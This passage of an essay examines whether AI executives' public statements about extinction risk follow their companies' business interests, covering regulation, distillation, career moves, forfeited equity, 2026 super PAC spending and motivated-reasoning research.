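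Anthropic (2026) denies this. It says effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. This is a good answer for laws like New York's, which exempts smaller developers, but a weaker one for the stronger policy Anthropic (2026) set out in July, under which governments would eventually be able to slow or block the deployment of dangerous models. If officials blocked every new model above some level of capability, today's leading companies could keep their lead.

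Leaders' policy positions overlap most clearly with their business interests on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic wants the government to curb "distillation attacks," partly to keep its technology from authoritarian states, and this would also make its models harder to copy. Zuckerberg, whose company has been catching up, defends distillation on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Each position benefits the company that holds it, though either could be right.

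### Warning about a product while selling shares in it

Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei on October 5, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senator could not understand how the company could ask Americans to invest while warning them that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction." He said investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, or about 42 times revenue.

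Moreno's complaint that alarm and selling shares are hard to combine fits badly with the idea that alarm helps to sell shares. But the two are not entirely at odds. An investor who pays 42 times revenue is betting that AI will become vastly more capable, and the case for worry starts from the same premise. Warnings may persuade investors that the technology is powerful without persuading them that it will kill them. Warnings also invite regulation, lawsuits and hostile letters from senators, which investors dislike, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

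### What an interest can show

A company's financial interest in a claim is a good reason not to rely on its word, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. Vaccine makers profit from the true claim that their vaccines work, while tobacco companies profited for decades from the false claim that nobody had proved cigarettes caused cancer. In both cases, people outside the companies had to study patients to find out whether the claim was true.

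The same applies to Huang's 0% and Amodei's 25%. A remark is informative to the extent that the speaker would have said something different if the facts were different. Huang would have a strong reason to reassure the public even if he privately had doubts, so his reassurance should change listeners' views only a little. His arguments about containment and verification, like Russell's coffee robot argument, don't depend on the honesty of the person making them.

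One way to estimate how much an interest influences a person's view is to see whether the view changes when the interest does. This test is imperfect because people dislike admitting they were wrong, so they can keep a view after the interest that produced it is gone. New evidence may also emerge in the same year that a person changes jobs, making it hard to tell which one changed their view.

| Person | What changed | View of the danger before | View afterwards |
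|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs | Called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" | "Zero concerns" |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta set out to build superintelligence in mid-2025 | Called doomsday talk irresponsible in 2017 | Says AI could put "humanity in peril" |
| Alexandr Wang | Moved from Scale AI to Meta in June 2025 | Co-wrote a paper on the dangers of superintelligence | Doubts that people could control it |
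| Mustafa Suleyman | Moved from Inflection AI to Microsoft in March 2024 | Signed the extinction statement, then called the debate a distraction | Says nobody has a reassuring answer on control |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in April 2024 | Worried | Worried |

It is hard to tell whether working at Meta changed LeCun's view of the danger, because he had said little in public about extinction before Facebook hired him in December 2013, when he was a professor at New York University. His opinion of the danger suited Meta, but he also called language models a dead end while the company was spending billions on them, which makes it more likely that he was saying what he thought. He has kept both opinions since leaving Meta, though AMI Labs gives him a new reason to describe language models as limited.

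Zuckerberg's statements about open weights have closely followed Meta's interests. He became more selective about them after Meta had spent heavily to catch up. His statements about danger, however, became graver as Meta's stake in superintelligence grew, which counts against the simple charge that money makes leaders deny risk. Still, the danger he stresses is that rival labs will hoard power, and Meta can present its own products as the solution.

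Wang continued to warn about risk after changing employers, even though he now runs a division that is trying to build superintelligence. Suleyman made his two most contradictory statements within four months of each other at the same company, so a change of business interest can't explain the contradiction. Huang has sold chips since 1993, and his interest has grown without ever changing direction, so it isn't possible to test whether his views would change with it.

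### People who gave up money

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, where he worked on forecasting and governance, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, but OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public, and he kept them. Jacob Coxon later gave up unvested shares in Anthropic. Hinton left his job at Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

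Skeptics who made a comparable sacrifice are hard to find, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because an employee who thinks AI is safe rarely has to resign to say so. Sacrifice can also bring other rewards, such as public attention and the respect of people who share the worry. The researchers' sacrifice makes the marketing theory implausible for them, but doesn't rule out that theory for the executives they left behind.

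### Political spending up to the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their backers spent heavily on the November 2026 US elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by the nonpartisan watchdog Campaign Legal Center, puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million by late September. It treats both OpenAI and Anthropic as interested parties.

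Leading the Future, the largest network, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to support friendly candidates and oppose politicians it regarded as holding the industry back. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told Axios that its candidates would pass a "smart national regulatory framework" that creates jobs and beats China. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, adds that the network wants this framework to override state laws.

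Meta put $65 million into four committees of its own. A Meta vice president told Quartz that a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" was threatening American innovation. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that the company later took back $25 million, which a spokesperson described only as "adjustments."

Public First, a network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

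| Network | Main known donors | Stated aim | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | One national rulebook with light regulation | Began with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election |
| Meta's committees | Meta | Elect state politicians friendly to AI | $65 million, less $25 million in refunds |
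| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit arm; Amodei, $1 million | Transparency, safeguards, chip export controls, and no override of state laws without stronger federal ones | Nonprofit arm had raised over $80 million by June 30 |

Anthropic says neither of its two $20 million gifts may be used to influence an election. It didn't mention this limit when it announced the first gift in February, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described it as money for candidates. The limit is also weaker than it appears, because paying for a group's educational work frees the group's other donations for campaigns.

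The two big networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records and puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of the risk.

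After that, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent the most on a competitive November race in South Carolina, where the Republican Senate candidate it backed with $4.8 million lost. Over the whole cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. In California, Johnson and Kimelman (2026) calculated in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to outside groups working on state legislative races.

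These donations show which rules the donors want and how much they will pay for them. They are poor evidence of what the donors believe about extinction, since a donor can fear AI and still prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. At OpenAI, for example, Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, while Altman called for a slowdown in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that by October 1 Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction." He may have changed his mind about regulation or noticed that the spending was unpopular.

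### Explanations other than calculation

Business interests can shape what these leaders say even if none of them is lying. Companies may select people with convenient beliefs. Someone who thinks building advanced AI is reckless under any circumstances is unlikely to found an AI company, and may quit one, as Coxon did. The people who remain either doubt the danger or think building is justified anyway.

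Decent evidence suggests that founders are unusually optimistic, at least about business. When Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 new entrepreneurs in the 1980s, 81% gave their own company at least a 70% chance of success, and a third were certain it would succeed. Nobody has shown that this optimism extends to the risk of human extinction. Worry about AI can also lead people to start AI companies, as it did for Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI partly over safety.

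Motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely reach the conclusions that suit them, has stronger experimental support. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each could earn a bonus by accurately guessing what a judge would award. Students who learned their roles before reading the file interpreted it in their own favor despite the bonus. The plaintiffs guessed much higher awards than the defendants, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When students learned their roles after reading the file, the gap shrank and only 6% of pairs failed to settle.

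No such experiment exists for AI executives, who have far more at stake than a student's bonus. If they reason the same way, Huang will find it easy to accept that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, without either noticing anything wrong with his own reasoning.

Professional background probably also matters. Huang comes from chip design and talks about AI safety much as an engineer talks about verifying a circuit. In Severin Field's survey, people in industry were more likely than safety researchers to think that the risks are overstated, though selection or self-interest could explain this as easily as training. Background doesn't fully explain leaders' views, since LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher and still disagrees with him about whether AI could kill everyone.
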